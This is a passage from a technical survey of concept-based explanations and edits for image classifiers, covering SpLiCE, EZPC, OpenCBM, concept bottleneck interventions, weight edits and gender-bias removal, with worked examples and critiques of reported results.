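Averaging the weights over a class can reveal patterns in a dataset. "Lilac flowers" was a prominent concept for ImageNet's monarch butterflies, and nearly half of the validation images contained purple flowers. In CIFAR-100, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman", while the clothing concepts for "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". These results describe the photographs as CLIP represents them, but they don't establish that a classifier uses the flowers to recognise the butterfly. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*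 (2025) accordingly calls SpLiCE primarily an interpretation method rather than a classification model.

### What the words leave out

To measure how much the words capture, Bhalla and colleagues rebuilt each embedding from its words and classified it by comparing it with the class names. With 20 to 35 words per image, accuracy fell from 90% to 86% on Caltech101 (photographs of objects) and from 92% to 83% on VOC 2007 (everyday scenes). It hardly changed on two other datasets. With 512 words per image, accuracy recovered completely, but that many words can reproduce a 512-entry embedding regardless of what they mean.

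The rebuilt embeddings are not close to the originals. Their cosine similarity was often no better than with a vocabulary of random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the missing part is mostly noise without meaning, since accuracy held up, but this can't be the whole explanation. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), a different CLIP model scored 47% on birds and 53% on ImageNet, while SpLiCE scored 7% and 30%. The missing part contained much of what distinguishes these classes. Bhalla and colleagues also note that one or two common words can't describe a red-breasted merganser. Adding the class names to the vocabulary raised ImageNet accuracy considerably, but allows circular explanations.

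For CLIP's zero-shot classifier (the one that compares an image with class names), the effect of the remainder can be calculated exactly. Let $x$ be the original image embedding, $\rho$ the length of $x - \mu$, and $r = z - Cw$ the part of $z$ that the words miss. Then $x = \mu + \rho\,(Cw + r)$, and the score of a class with text embedding $t_k$ is

$$t_k \cdot x = t_k \cdot \mu \;+\; \rho \sum_j w_j \,(t_k \cdot c_j) \;+\; \rho\, t_k \cdot r$$

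The first term is the same for every image, the second is the sum of the words' contributions, and the third is the contribution of the remainder. Suppose "monarch butterfly" leads the next class by 0.03, with 0.01 from the words, 0.02 from the remainder and no difference in the first term. An explanation that lists only the words leaves out two thirds of the lead, so it should also list the remainder on its own line. The penalty also shrinks the weights of the words it keeps, so it is fairer to refit those weights without the penalty first. Otherwise, part of the contribution of a word such as "dog" is counted in the remainder.

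### From another network into CLIP's space

SpLiCE needs an embedding from CLIP. To describe a different network in words, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023), fit a linear map from its embeddings $f(x_i)$ to CLIP's embeddings $z_i$ of the same images:

$$\min_{A,\,b} \sum_i \lVert A f(x_i) + b - z_i \rVert^2$$

This is the same kind of map that Mangal and colleagues used to check concepts in a trained classifier. It needs images but no labels. Moayeri and colleagues found that a linear map works well even between very different networks. After mapping, they could classify images by comparing them with class names. This was sometimes more accurate than CLIP, although the networks were much smaller and were trained on a fraction of the data.

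A phrase with text embedding $t$ gets the score

$$t \cdot (A f(x) + b) = (A^\top t) \cdot f(x) + t \cdot b$$

so $A^\top t$ is a concept vector in the original network's own space.

The map is fitted without the class layer, so its explanations are not guaranteed to reflect the original decision, an objection Sammani and colleagues also make. If an x-ray classifier relies on a mark left by one hospital's scanner and CLIP's embeddings don't encode that mark, the map will discard it and no phrase will reveal it. The opposite error is harder to notice. A network might recognise zebras without representing stripes separately. Since zebras are striped, the map can still learn to predict CLIP's "striped" from the network's "zebra", making it appear that the network detected stripes.

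The first thing to report is therefore the map's error on new images, as a share of the total variation in CLIP's embeddings. But a low error only means that the network contains most of the information in CLIP's embeddings of those images. The network may also contain information that the embeddings lack, and the class layer may depend on it.

### Rebuilding the class layer from chosen concepts

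Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Explain via Any Concept*, bring the class layer into the explanation. Their method, OpenCBM, trains an image encoder on the task while keeping its embeddings aligned with CLIP's. Afterwards, the user supplies any list of phrases, and the method rebuilds the trained weights $w_k$ of each class from their text embeddings:

$$w_k = \sum_j a_{kj}\, t_j + r_k$$

If the phrases leave a large $r_k$, the method finds the concept closest to it, adds that concept to the list, and repeats until $r_k$ is small. This can suggest concepts that the user forgot.

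Multiplying both sides by the embedding $z$ splits the class score into $\sum_j a_{kj}\,(t_j \cdot z)$ and $r_k \cdot z$. The second term has the same form as the residual in PCBM-h, but PCBM-h fits its residual to correct a bottleneck's errors, whereas $r_k$ is the unnamed part of the classifier's existing weights. Keeping $r_k$ therefore leaves every prediction unchanged.

A small remainder $r_k$ can still determine a prediction. Suppose a class has the weights $(3, 1)$ and the only phrase on the list, "stripes", has the text embedding $(1, 0)$. The named part is then $(3, 0)$ and $r_k$ is $(0, 1)$, which accounts for a tenth of the weights' squared length. But for an image with the embedding $(1, 5)$, stripes contribute 3 to the score and $r_k$ contributes 5. A report should therefore give both the length of $r_k$ and its contribution to the score, either for each image or as a distribution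 over many images.

OpenCBM doesn't explain the hospital's finished network as it stands, because it trains the encoder to align it with CLIP. For a frozen network, one could instead rebuild the class weights from Moayeri and colleagues' vectors $A^\top t$. The algebra is the same, but the error of the map would then affect what each name means.

### The smallest change that corrects a mistake

When a classifier gets an image wrong, a user may prefer to ask what would have had to be different. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, answer in concepts. Their example is a zebra that a network classifies as a dog because its stripes are faint. They learn concept vectors $c_j$ from example images, as Kim and colleagues do, and add them to the image's embedding $z$ in whatever amounts correct the prediction. If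 $h$ is the rest of the classifier, $y$ the correct class and $L$ the classification loss, they minimise

$$L\Big(h\Big(z + \sum_j w_j c_j\Big),\, y\Big) + \alpha \sum_j |w_j| + \beta \lVert w \rVert$$

The penalties keep the change small and limited to a few concepts, and bounds on each $w_j$ keep it plausible. The sign of a weight shows whether more (positive) or less (negative) of the concept would have helped.

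In an invented example with a linear class layer, "dog" scores 1.0 higher than "zebra". Each added unit of "stripes" reduces this lead by 0.5, and each added unit of "snow" increases it by 0.8. Adding 2 units of stripes would close the gap, and so would removing 1.25 units of snow. The method selects the snow edit because it is smaller. Its explanation, "too much snow", is correct, but so is "too few stripes". The choice also depends on the lengths of the concept vectors. Doubling the length of "stripes" would halve the units needed to 1, making stripes the smaller change.

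Unlike the methods above, this approach uses the original classifier to compute the new prediction, so a user can verify that the change corrects the mistake. This check doesn't show that the changed embedding corresponds to any possible photograph, or that the "snow" vector represents only snow. A counterfactual also doesn't divide the original score into parts, so there is no remainder to report. The corresponding figures are the share of mistakes that no permitted change can correct and the share that random vectors of the same length correct equally well.

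CounTEX, introduced in *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space* (2023), gets its concept directions from CLIP's text encoder instead of from example images. Each direction is the embedding of a phrase with the concept minus the embedding of a neutral phrase. The subtraction also cancels any offset that all text embeddings share. Since the classifier has its own embedding space, CounTEX needs a projection into CLIP's space and another one back. This round trip can change the classifier's prediction even when no concept has been changed. Anyone using CounTEX should report how often that happens before attributing a changed prediction to a concept.

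### CLIP's own predictions in concepts

Ozdemir and colleagues explain CLIP's zero-shot predictions with a method called EZPC. SpLiCE solves a new problem for every image, whereas EZPC learns one matrix $A$, with a column for each concept, and applies it to both images and class names. An image embedding $x$ becomes the concept scores $A^\top x$, and a class name becomes $A^\top t_k$. The class score is the dot product of the two:

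$$s_k = (A^\top x) \cdot (A^\top t_k) = \sum_j (a_j \cdot x)(a_j \cdot t_k)$$

where $a_j$ is column $j$. A concept contributes a lot when it fits both the image and the class name.

The obvious choice for $A$ is the matrix $\Phi$ of CLIP's text embeddings for the concepts. With that choice, the model was right on 1.3% of images from 80 classes and on none from 20 others, which is what we would expect if it gave every image the same class. The text embeddings of two different concepts have an average cosine similarity of 0.69, so their common part probably drowns out the differences between images. EZPC therefore starts from $\Phi$ and trains $A$ to minimise

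$$\frac{1}{dm} \sum_{i,j} (A_{ij} - \Phi_{ij})^2 + \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}$$

for $m$ concepts and embeddings with $d$ entries. The first term keeps the columns near the concept phrases. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when EZPC and CLIP give every class the same probability. It needs no class labels.

The table gives the results for one small CLIP model. Ozdemir and colleagues trained $A$ on 80% of the classes. The accuracy columns show the harmonic mean of the accuracy on those classes and the accuracy on the remaining 20%. The last column shows how often EZPC and CLIP predict the same class for the same image.

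| Dataset | CLIP accuracy | EZPC accuracy | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 40.8% | 40.3% | 80.3% |
| ImageNet100 | 69.3% | 68.2% | 92.9% |
| Birds | 47.4% | 46.5% | 84.0% |
| ImageNet | 53.0% | 48.1% | 72.4% |
| Places365 | 36.2% | 35.2% | 79.9% |

On CIFAR-100, the accuracies of EZPC and CLIP differ by half a point, but their predictions differ on almost a fifth of the images. On ImageNet, their predictions differ on more than a quarter. Ozdemir and colleagues attribute this to greater ambiguity among the classes. EZPC cannot explain CLIP's answer when the two disagree, and a tool built on EZPC should flag each of these cases.

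The contributions add up to EZPC's class score, which is why the paper calls its explanations faithful by construction. CLIP's own score, $x \cdot t_k$, can differ. The remainder for an image is the difference between the two scores, or between the winning class's leads under the two models. It is easy to compute because both models are available.

Ozdemir's team also tested the effect of removing concepts. For 5,000 images from ImageNet100, they subtracted the ten largest contributions from the predicted class's score. This changed the prediction for 16.9% of the images, compared with 1.4% when they subtracted ten random contributions. They conclude that CLIP causally uses these concepts. The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because they changed only EZPC's score and didn't rerun CLIP. Subtracting the ten largest terms of a sum is also bound to lower it more than subtracting ten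 random ones. The more useful result may be that 83% of predictions stayed the same without the ten concepts that EZPC shows the user. An average image activates 490 concepts above a small threshold, so those ten leave out most of the explanation.

The concepts may also no longer match their names after training. A concept's column then has an average cosine similarity of 0.65 with the text embedding it started from, which is lower than the 0.69 between two unrelated phrases. Ozdemir and colleagues still read the 0.65 as a sign that the concepts kept their meaning. If the columns all moved in a common direction, each could still be closest to its own phrase, but the average alone can't confirm this. Some explanations do look wrong. For the bird "cardinal", EZPC lists "a red crest on the head" but also "a pack of dholes", which are wild dogs. With a larger $\lambda$, agreement with CLIP has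 priority over the phrases, and more unrelated concepts appear.

### Class names as the bridge

Sammani and colleagues avoid CLIP altogether. They connect a frozen classifier to language through something it already has, the names of its classes. Their text encoder is a small sentence model trained only on text. The conversion has four steps:

1. Embed a prompt such as "an image of a goldfish" for every class, which gives the vectors $u_k$.
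2. Train a small network that maps the classifier's embedding of an image to a vector $\tilde f$ in the text space. Everything else stays frozen.
3. Embed 20,000 common English words as $c_j$, leaving out the class names, their synonyms and their broader categories. The concept scores are $\tilde f \cdot c_j$.
4. Use the text similarity $c_j \cdot u_k$ as the weight of concept $j$ for class $k$. No training takes place in this step.

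The loss in step 2 compares the new class scores $s_k = \tilde f \cdot u_k$ with the probabilities $o_k$ that the original classifier gives for the same image:

$$-\sum_k o_k \ln \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}}$$

It therefore rewards imitating the classifier, including its mistakes, and doesn't use the true labels. Across 40 ImageNet classifiers, the mapped versions lost about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on average.

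Putting the words in between costs more. The final class score is

$$\sum_j (\tilde f \cdot c_j)(c_j \cdot u_k) = \tilde f^\top \Big(\sum_j c_j c_j^\top\Big) u_k$$

If the matrix in brackets were the identity, the words would leave the score unchanged at $\tilde f \cdot u_k$. In practice the matrix distorts the scores. A ResNet-50 classified 76.1% of ImageNet images correctly in its original form, 75.8% after mapping, and 73.9% when the scores were computed through the words. The best converted model reached 86.4%, down from 87.5% before conversion.

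Sammani and colleagues argue that the conversion preserves the classifier's reasoning because it reproduces the distribution over classes and leaves the backbone unchanged. This claim goes further than the results support, because two models can produce similar probabilities for different reasons, and the conversion uses the original class layer only as a teacher. A user should ask for the share of predictions that match the original classifier's, both for the mapped classifier and for the version with words, because agreement is lost for different reasons at each stage.

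The names need even more caution. The mapping is trained only on each image's similarities to the class prompts. If it places goldfish photographs near "goldfish" in the text space, they will also be near "orange", whether or not the network responds to the colour. The errors that Sammani and colleagues report fit this account. For the bird called a drake, the concepts include "Rihanna" and "lyric", evidently from the musician Drake, and the parrot "African grey" activates "Ethiopian". They point out that these words make up only about 0.01% of the class score. But lyrics aren't visible in photographs of ducks, so the association must have come through the class name. The problem could be worse with few classes. For a satellite dataset with ten classes, the training loss uses only ten similarities to determine a vector with 384 entries.

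They also tested whether the concepts matter to the converted model. They took five relevant concepts for each of ten ImageNet classes, then set the concepts for each image's own class to zero. Accuracy fell by about 20 points, from 96.8% to 76.0% for a ResNet-50. Like EZPC's removal test, this measures how much the converted model depends on the concepts, not how much the original does.

### Named parts of an activation map

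Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, return to the original class layer. Their language-anchored decomposition works inside the frozen network, at the layer where activations still have positions in the image. For one class it proceeds as follows:

1. A language model proposes 25 short concepts, such as "pointy ears" for a cat.
2. For each position on a grid, draw a small red circle on the photograph there and compute CLIP's similarity to every concept. This yields a rough map of where each concept is. The matrix $S$ has a row for each position and a column for each concept.
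3. Collect the network's activations at the same positions in a matrix $\bar A$, and find the non-negative matrix $W$ that minimises $\tfrac{1}{2} \lVert \bar A - S W^\top \rVert^2$. Each column of $W$ is the activation pattern that goes with one concept.
4. For a new image, keep $W$ fixed and find the non-negative $\hat S$ that best rebuilds its activations. CLIP is no longer involved.

Earlier methods of this kind learn both matrices, and a person has to guess afterwards what each pattern means. Here, the maps from CLIP fix the names in advance.

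The rebuilt activations $\hat S W^\top$ pass through the classifier's own class layer, so Akash and colleagues can measure whether the prediction stays the same. They also add and remove the most important concepts. The insertion score is high if a few concepts are enough to restore the prediction, and the deletion score is high if removing them damages it.

| Images and network | Prediction kept | Insertion | Deletion |
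|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| Places365, ResNet-50 | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.880 |
| Retinal photographs, DenseNet-121 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.954 |
| Skin lesions, ConvNeXt-Small | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.418 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The first column is less impressive than it looks because the patterns in $W$ come from images of a single class, so the network may assign almost any mixture of them to that class. A version that also learned the coefficients, without using names, kept every prediction too. Its deletion score on ImageNet was only 0.507, compared with 0.902 with the maps fixed, so holding the maps fixed led to patterns the classifier depends on more. Names aren't essential for finding such patterns, however, since FACE, which doesn't use names, scored 0.939.

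The last two rows show the method's limits. On skin lesions, concepts such as "irregular shape" were mapped to the lesion's border, while the network evidently relied on the texture inside. Removing the concepts left that texture in place. The ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, makes its prediction from a separate summary vector that the decomposition left intact, so deleting concepts could hardly affect the result. Its maps were also diffuse, with "large ears" covering an elephant's whole head. Akash and colleagues report both cases as failures to localise the evidence and say that transformers need a different formulation.

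For each image, the method lists its concepts with percentages. Each percentage is the concept's strength divided by the total strength of all 25, so the list adds up to 100% even if the concepts reconstruct the activations poorly. Akash and colleagues report a reconstruction error of 1.483 on ImageNet with 25 concepts, but without the overall size of the activations, a reader can't tell what share is missing. Dividing the squared error by the squared length of the activations would give that share. Averaging the remainder, $\bar A - \hat S W^\top$, over all positions and multiplying by the weights of the linear class layer gives the exact number of points in the decision that the 25 concepts leave unexplained.

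## Editing decisions through named concepts

The photograph from the invented fruit example shows how an intervention differs from a global edit. Its scores are 2.0 for "yellow skin", 0.5 for "round shape" and −0.5 for "pointed ends", and the model predicts "lemon". Suppose the picture shows an orange under yellow light, so the score for "yellow skin" is wrong. An intervention replaces that score with a value that fits the picture.

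With "yellow skin" set to −1.0, the lemon score is $0.8 \cdot (-1.0) + 0.4 \cdot (-0.5) = -1.0$. The orange score is $-0.5 \cdot (-1.0) + 0.6 \cdot 0.5 - 0.4 \cdot (-0.5) = 1.0$, so the prediction flips to orange.

A global edit would change the "yellow skin" weights instead, for example by deleting them. The developer would then have to recompute predictions for a validation set, because the edit can affect any image.

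| | Lemon score | Orange score | Images affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1.4 | −0.5 | |
| "Yellow skin" score set to −1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | this photograph |
| "Yellow skin" weights deleted | −0.2 | 0.5 | every photograph |

Deleting the weights also corrects this photograph, but the model would then label a real lemon with the same three scores "orange" too. The right fix therefore depends on what caused the mistake. Oikarinen and colleagues sort their ImageNet model's mistakes into four types. If the image's label is wrong or ambiguous, the model needs no fix. If the list lacks the concept that separates two classes, someone has to add it and retrain the model. If a concept score is wrong, an intervention can correct it. If a weight is wrong, the fix is a global edit.

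### Choosing which concept to correct

Checking all 112 bird attributes in a photograph would take longer than looking the bird up. In their 2020 experiments, Koh and colleagues corrected x-ray concepts in one fixed order for all images. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead choose the next question separately for each image. Their rule, called CooP, gives every unanswered concept $i$ the value

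$$\alpha H_i + \beta I_i - \gamma q_i$$

and asks about the concept with the highest value. $H_i$ is the entropy of the model's prediction for the concept, which is high when the model is unsure. $I_i$ measures the concept's influence on the class prediction, and $q_i$ is the cost of getting an answer. After each answer the model updates its prediction, and the rule picks again until the budget runs out. Chauhan and colleagues scale the three terms to a common range and tune their weights on validation data.

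To compute the influence, let $P_k$ be the current probability of the predicted class, and $P_k(v)$ its probability if concept $i$ had the value $v$. Then

$$I_i = \Big| \sum_v p(c_i = v \mid x)\, P_k(v) - P_k \Big|$$

Increases and decreases can cancel in this formula. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and one answer would raise the class probability from 0.5 to 0.9 while the other would lower it to 0.1. The average is still 0.5, so the influence is zero, even though either answer would make the classification much more certain. The entropy term compensates for this because entropy is highest when the two answers are equally likely. On birds, each term alone gave better results than a fixed order, and the two together did best.

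Chauhan and colleagues tested CooP on birds, knee x-rays and chest x-rays. For the chest x-rays, they set the cost of a concept to 1, 3 or 10 depending on whether a layperson could judge it or only a radiologist. CooP did better than a fixed order on all three datasets, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain after five questions, 5–10% in the abstract and 20–25% in the results section. A policy trained by reinforcement learning was slightly better than CooP on knee x-rays after the first few questions, but much worse on chest x-rays.

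The answers came from the datasets' labels rather than from people, and this matters most for birds. In one example, CooP selects questions about the colour under the tail, which is in shadow, and the shape of the wing, which is folded. A fixed order instead includes a question about the bill, which the model can already detect. CooP's questions cover features the model can't detect, but a person looking at the same photograph couldn't answer them either. As in the 2020 experiments, the simulated answers were the typical attributes of the bird's species. CooP's advantage is more believable where the person has another source of information, such as a patient to examine.

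CooP also needs well-calibrated concept probabilities, which Chauhan and colleagues fitted using concept labels. A bottleneck built on CLIP without concept labels doesn't have these probabilities. Its user can still rank concepts by how much each adds to the predicted class's lead and check the top few against the picture. In the fruit example, "yellow skin" adds 2.6 to a lead of 1.9, so the user would check it first.

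### Entering a correction without a true value

CLIP similarities have no natural value for "not yellow", so a user has to choose a number, and that choice can decide the prediction. In the fruit example, lemon's lead is $1.3c - 0.7$ when the "yellow skin" score is $c$, so the prediction changes to "orange" only if $c$ falls below about 0.54. Lowering the score from 2.0 to 0 or −1.0 is enough to change the prediction, but lowering it to 1.0 is not.

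Oikarinen and colleagues' model classified a photograph of a strainer as a poke bonnet, a type of hat. When they lowered the score for "a hat" from 2.70 to 0, the prediction became correct. But their scores are standardised, so 0 is the average over the training images, not the value for "no hat".

How far the average is from "absent" depends on how common the concept is. Suppose a perfect score had only two values, and a share $p$ of the training images had the concept. After standardising, these values would be

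$$\text{absent: } -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} \qquad \text{present: } \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

If 10% of the images contain a hat, "absent" is −0.33 and "present" is 3, so entering 0 is a reasonable way to remove the hat. If 90% of the images contain a concept, "absent" is −3 and "present" is 0.33, so entering 0 would leave the concept almost fully present. Real CLIP scores for images with and without a concept overlap, so a developer should label a sample of images for each concept that users may correct. Users can then enter the average score of the images with the concept to add it, or the average score of those without it to remove it.

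*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir et al., 2026) uses text instead of numbers as the bottleneck. A frozen multimodal model writes several captions for each image, and a filter deletes class names and broader category terms. A separate text classifier then predicts the class from the captions alone. A user can correct the model by editing the text.

Cagliyan and colleagues tested such corrections on the 20 classes with the most mistakes in each dataset. They added one phrase to every caption and ran the same classifier again.

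| Dataset | Original captions | With one added concept |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 60.6% | 72.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.3% | 75.2% |
| Birds | 41.7% | 55.5% |

The paper gives these gains as 12.2, 13.0 and 13.8 points and presents them as evidence of faithfulness. But the added phrase was always the top-ranked concept of the image's correct class, whether or not it was visible. The ranking measures how much deleting a phrase lowers the classifier's score for that class, so adding the top phrase gave the classifier a strong hint about the answer. The test shows that the classifier responds to its own most influential phrases, and that even with the hint it was wrong on 44.5% of the bird images. A test of the benefit for a user who doesn't know the class would have to add only phrases that someone has confirmed from the picture. Adding the top phrase of a wrong class would be a useful control,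 since it should lower accuracy if the phrases work as described.

### Deleting a misleading cue

When the same mistake affects thousands of images, correcting scores one by one is too slow. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested global edits on classifiers that had learned a misleading cue, using ten scenarios with five classes each. In one scenario, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, while the test photographs of tables had none. They compared two ways of removing the cue, both of which consider only positive weights.

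The simpler rule, pruning, sets the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero. This also lowers the scores of tables relative to the other four classes. The second rule therefore scales up the remaining positive weights to restore their original sum:

$$\tilde w_i = w_i \left( 1 + \frac{\text{sum of pruned weights}}{\text{sum of remaining weights}} \right)$$

The lemon class has positive weights of 0.8 for "yellow skin" and 0.4 for "pointed ends". Pruning "yellow skin" raises the weight for "pointed ends" to $0.4 \cdot (1 + 0.8/0.4) = 1.2$.

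Pruning alone helped little. The paper's summary gives an average gain of 2.9 percentage points, but its ten results average only 1.9, and accuracy fell in three of them. With rescaling, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 75.0% and didn't fall in any scenario. Retraining the class layer on images from the test conditions raised accuracy to 85.9%, so the edit achieved almost half of that gain without any new images. However, the researchers knew which concept to delete, and a developer usually doesn't.

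### The user study

Yuksekgonul and colleagues then asked whether people could find the misleading concepts themselves. They recruited 30 volunteers, aiming for machine learning practitioners and researchers, and gave each nine scenarios. The scenarios included keyboards that always appeared with a cat, cars in snow and televisions with a fireplace. The concepts came from ConceptNet, and CLIP's text encoder produced their vectors.

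For each scenario, participants saw the five classes, the name of the affected class and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for it. Their task was to remove concepts that might stop the model from working well in the real world. The instructions suggested that concepts unrelated to the class might be good candidates. Participants didn't know what the misleading cue was, and they saw no accuracy figures until they had finished all nine scenarios.

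On average they removed 3.65 concepts per scenario and took 34 seconds. The researchers compared their choices with three alternatives:

- Random pruning removed the same number of concepts from the same ten.
- Greedy pruning also removed the same number, choosing at each step the concept whose removal raised accuracy under the test conditions most.
- Fine-tuning retrained the model on images from the test conditions.

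The table shows accuracy on the affected class, averaged over the nine scenarios.

| Model | Unedited | Random | Participants | Greedy | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 62.0% | 60.4% | 71.9% | 74.0% | 82.4% |
| With residual | 64.2% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 76.6% | 85.6% |

Participants raised the plain bottleneck's accuracy by 9.9 points, about four fifths of the gain from greedy pruning and half of the gain from fine-tuning. Every participant improved accuracy on average, and 26 of the 30 did so in at least six of the nine scenarios, but only eight did so in all nine. Because random pruning made the models slightly worse, the gain must have come from the choice of concepts, and participants evidently used the names to choose well.

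The benefit varied widely. On keyboards, the plain bottleneck's accuracy rose from 52.0% to 78.7%, but on televisions it rose only from 42.0% to 45.9%. In three scenarios, the participants did better than greedy pruning. This is possible because greedy pruning evaluates only the next removal and had to remove as many concepts as the participant did, even when the last ones removed were useful.

Higher accuracy on one class might only mean that the model predicts that class more often. In the scenario with beds and dogs, accuracy rose by 11.0 points on beds and by 1.8 points over all five classes. If the classes were equally common in the test set, the gain on beds alone would have raised overall accuracy by 2.2 points, so the other classes lost very little.

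The scenarios favoured editing in other ways. The misleading cue appeared in every training image of the class, and the participants knew which class to inspect. A developer inspecting a deployed model may face 200 classes with no hint that anything is wrong. The study also tested only flawed classifiers, so it can't show how often people would delete an odd-looking concept that the model needs.

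### Small edits to an ImageNet model

Oikarinen and colleagues made much smaller edits, starting from single mistakes. In one photograph, their model mistook a hamper for a shopping basket. The concept scores looked right, so the error came from the weights. Because hampers are more often woven than shopping baskets, the researchers increased the weight of the concept "made of rope or string" for "hamper" by $\Delta w$ and decreased its weight for "shopping basket" by the same amount.

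If the wrong class leads by $\Delta a$ and the chosen concept has the score $c$, the edit changes the lead by $2c\,\Delta w$. To make the right class win by a margin $b$, we need

$$\Delta w = \frac{\Delta a + b}{2c}$$

The researchers typically set $b$ between 0.2 and 2. The concept should have a high score in the image, because a low score requires a large weight change. To turn the fruit photograph into an "orange" with a margin of 0.2, the "round shape" weights would have to change by $(1.9 + 0.2)/(2 \cdot 0.5) = 2.1$, which is far more than any weight in the example. "Round shape" would then dominate the decision for every other fruit. "Yellow skin" would need a change of only 0.525, but the model would then treat yellow skin as a sign of oranges. A good edit therefore needs a concept that scores high in this image, is relevant to the right class and is rare elsewhere.

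Oikarinen's team reports five edits that together changed ten of the class layer's 4.5 million weights. On the validation set, the edits corrected 38 wrong predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. The researchers note that the edits affected only ten classes, which have 500 validation images in total, and that the net gain of 21 correct predictions raised accuracy on those images by 4.2 percentage points.

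These five are the edits that helped on the validation set, and the final figures come from the same set, so the reported gain is probably too high. A developer should measure edits on a third set of images, not used to find the mistakes or choose between edits. Even the successful edits spoiled almost one prediction for every two they corrected, which a developer can't see by looking only at the image that prompted the edit.

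### Removing gendered concepts

Deleting a concept could also make a classifier fairer, but the results were disappointing in an experiment on gender bias. In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) used 20,792 images of 200 activities from ImSitu, a dataset of photographs labelled with what people are doing. They built a bottleneck with CLIP scores and concepts from GPT-3.

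Bias amplification compares how accurately the gender of the person in a photograph can be guessed using only the activity the model predicts, and using only the true activity. Random errors are first added to the true activity labels until they are as inaccurate as the model's predictions. If the model's predictions still allow better guesses, the model has strengthened the link between gender and activity. The bottleneck's amplification was 8.19%, slightly below the 8.68% of a network trained directly on CLIP's embeddings.

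To find biased concepts, Tong and colleagues trained the bottleneck to predict gender and looked at which concepts had the largest weights. Some were obvious, such as "a necktie" and "a blouse", but "clay" and "a mat" were also among the ten strongest signs of a man. They also had a language model rate every concept for its association with gender, which produced a list of 46 concepts to remove.

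Removing the biased concepts and retraining didn't make the model fairer. Tong and colleagues suggest that the new class layer recovered the same information from other concepts. Their explanation is likely, because the list started with 1,976 concepts and each embedding has only 512 entries.

Setting the unwanted scores to zero at prediction time, while keeping the old weights, lowered amplification by 0.5 points for the 50 concepts found by predicting gender and by 0.3 points for the 46 rated by the language model. Accuracy fell by about 0.6 points. The class layer could no longer adapt, but other concepts still carried information about gender under the old weights.

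The paper's main result, a 28% reduction, came from two other methods. One keeps only the highest concept scores for each image and sets the rest to zero. The other is adversarial debiasing, in which a second network is trained to predict gender from the model's output while the class layer is trained to prevent that prediction. Together they lowered amplification to 6.29%, with an accuracy of 42.69% compared with 44.10% for the network without concepts. Adversarial debiasing needs gender labels, so a user can't do it just by reading the concept names.

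### When corrections help

Real datasets make it hard to find out why an edit failed, because nobody knows the true rule that links concepts and classes. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues therefore generated pictures of fictional robots for *Measuring What Matters* (2026). Each robot is a "Glorp" or a "Drent" according to a known, partly random rule based on body parts such as the head and feet. They trained models with different concept lists and then corrected the concepts the models were unsure about. The corrections were either always right or came from a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time.

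| Concepts | Uncorrected | Perfect answers | 80% expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concepts in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Concepts people would list from the training images | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% |
| Concepts written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% | 55.4% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% | 58.7% |

A network without concepts was right 88% of the time, and only the bottleneck with the true concepts beat it. In the last three rows, which use Oikarinen and colleagues' design, even perfect answers made the model worse. With CLIP's labels, its accuracy ended up barely above 50%.

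To find out why corrections lowered accuracy, Skirzyński and colleagues entered the model's own answers as corrections. If the model gave "square head" a score of 0.7, they entered 1. This doesn't change whether the concept counts as present, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. The class layer had evidently relied on small differences between scores, a form of leakage, and any yes-or-no correction erased them. They saw the same drop on two real datasets. A developer can run this test without concept labels, and should do so before letting users correct scores.

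Corrections also can't supply a concept that isn't on the list. In the second row, the list contained only the six types of foot seen in training, and 40% of the test robots had other types. With every concept corrected, the model was right on 77% of these robots and 92% of the rest.

The gain also depends on which concepts the helper gets right. The simulated expert and a language model that inspected the pictures both answered about 80% of the questions correctly, but the bottleneck achieved 42% of the gain from perfect answers with the expert and only 11% with the language model. The language model did no better than guessing on whether a robot had knees, the concept that needed correction most often.

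A global edit can also undermine later interventions, as it did with the knees. The model couldn't detect them, so a developer might reasonably stop it from using them. When Skirzyński and colleagues required the knee concept's weight not to be negative, training set it to zero, and accuracy before corrections rose. But correcting every concept then added only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the unedited model, because correcting the knee concept no longer had any effect. Before deleting a concept because its score is unreliable, a developer should consider whether a person will be available to correct that score.

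Having a person check more concepts doesn't always save more work. In a second benchmark, models classified pictures of completed Sudoku boards as valid or invalid and passed uncertain cases to a person. The concepts were the 27 rows, columns and blocks. With a 99% accuracy target, a standard bottleneck handled 79.8% of clear pictures alone. Having a person check up to three concepts on each remaining board raised this to 84.0%, and checking all the concepts raised it to 88.5%. But after subtracting the work of checking, the net work saved was 81.9% with up to three concepts and 74.5% with all of them.

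### How edits fail, and how to check

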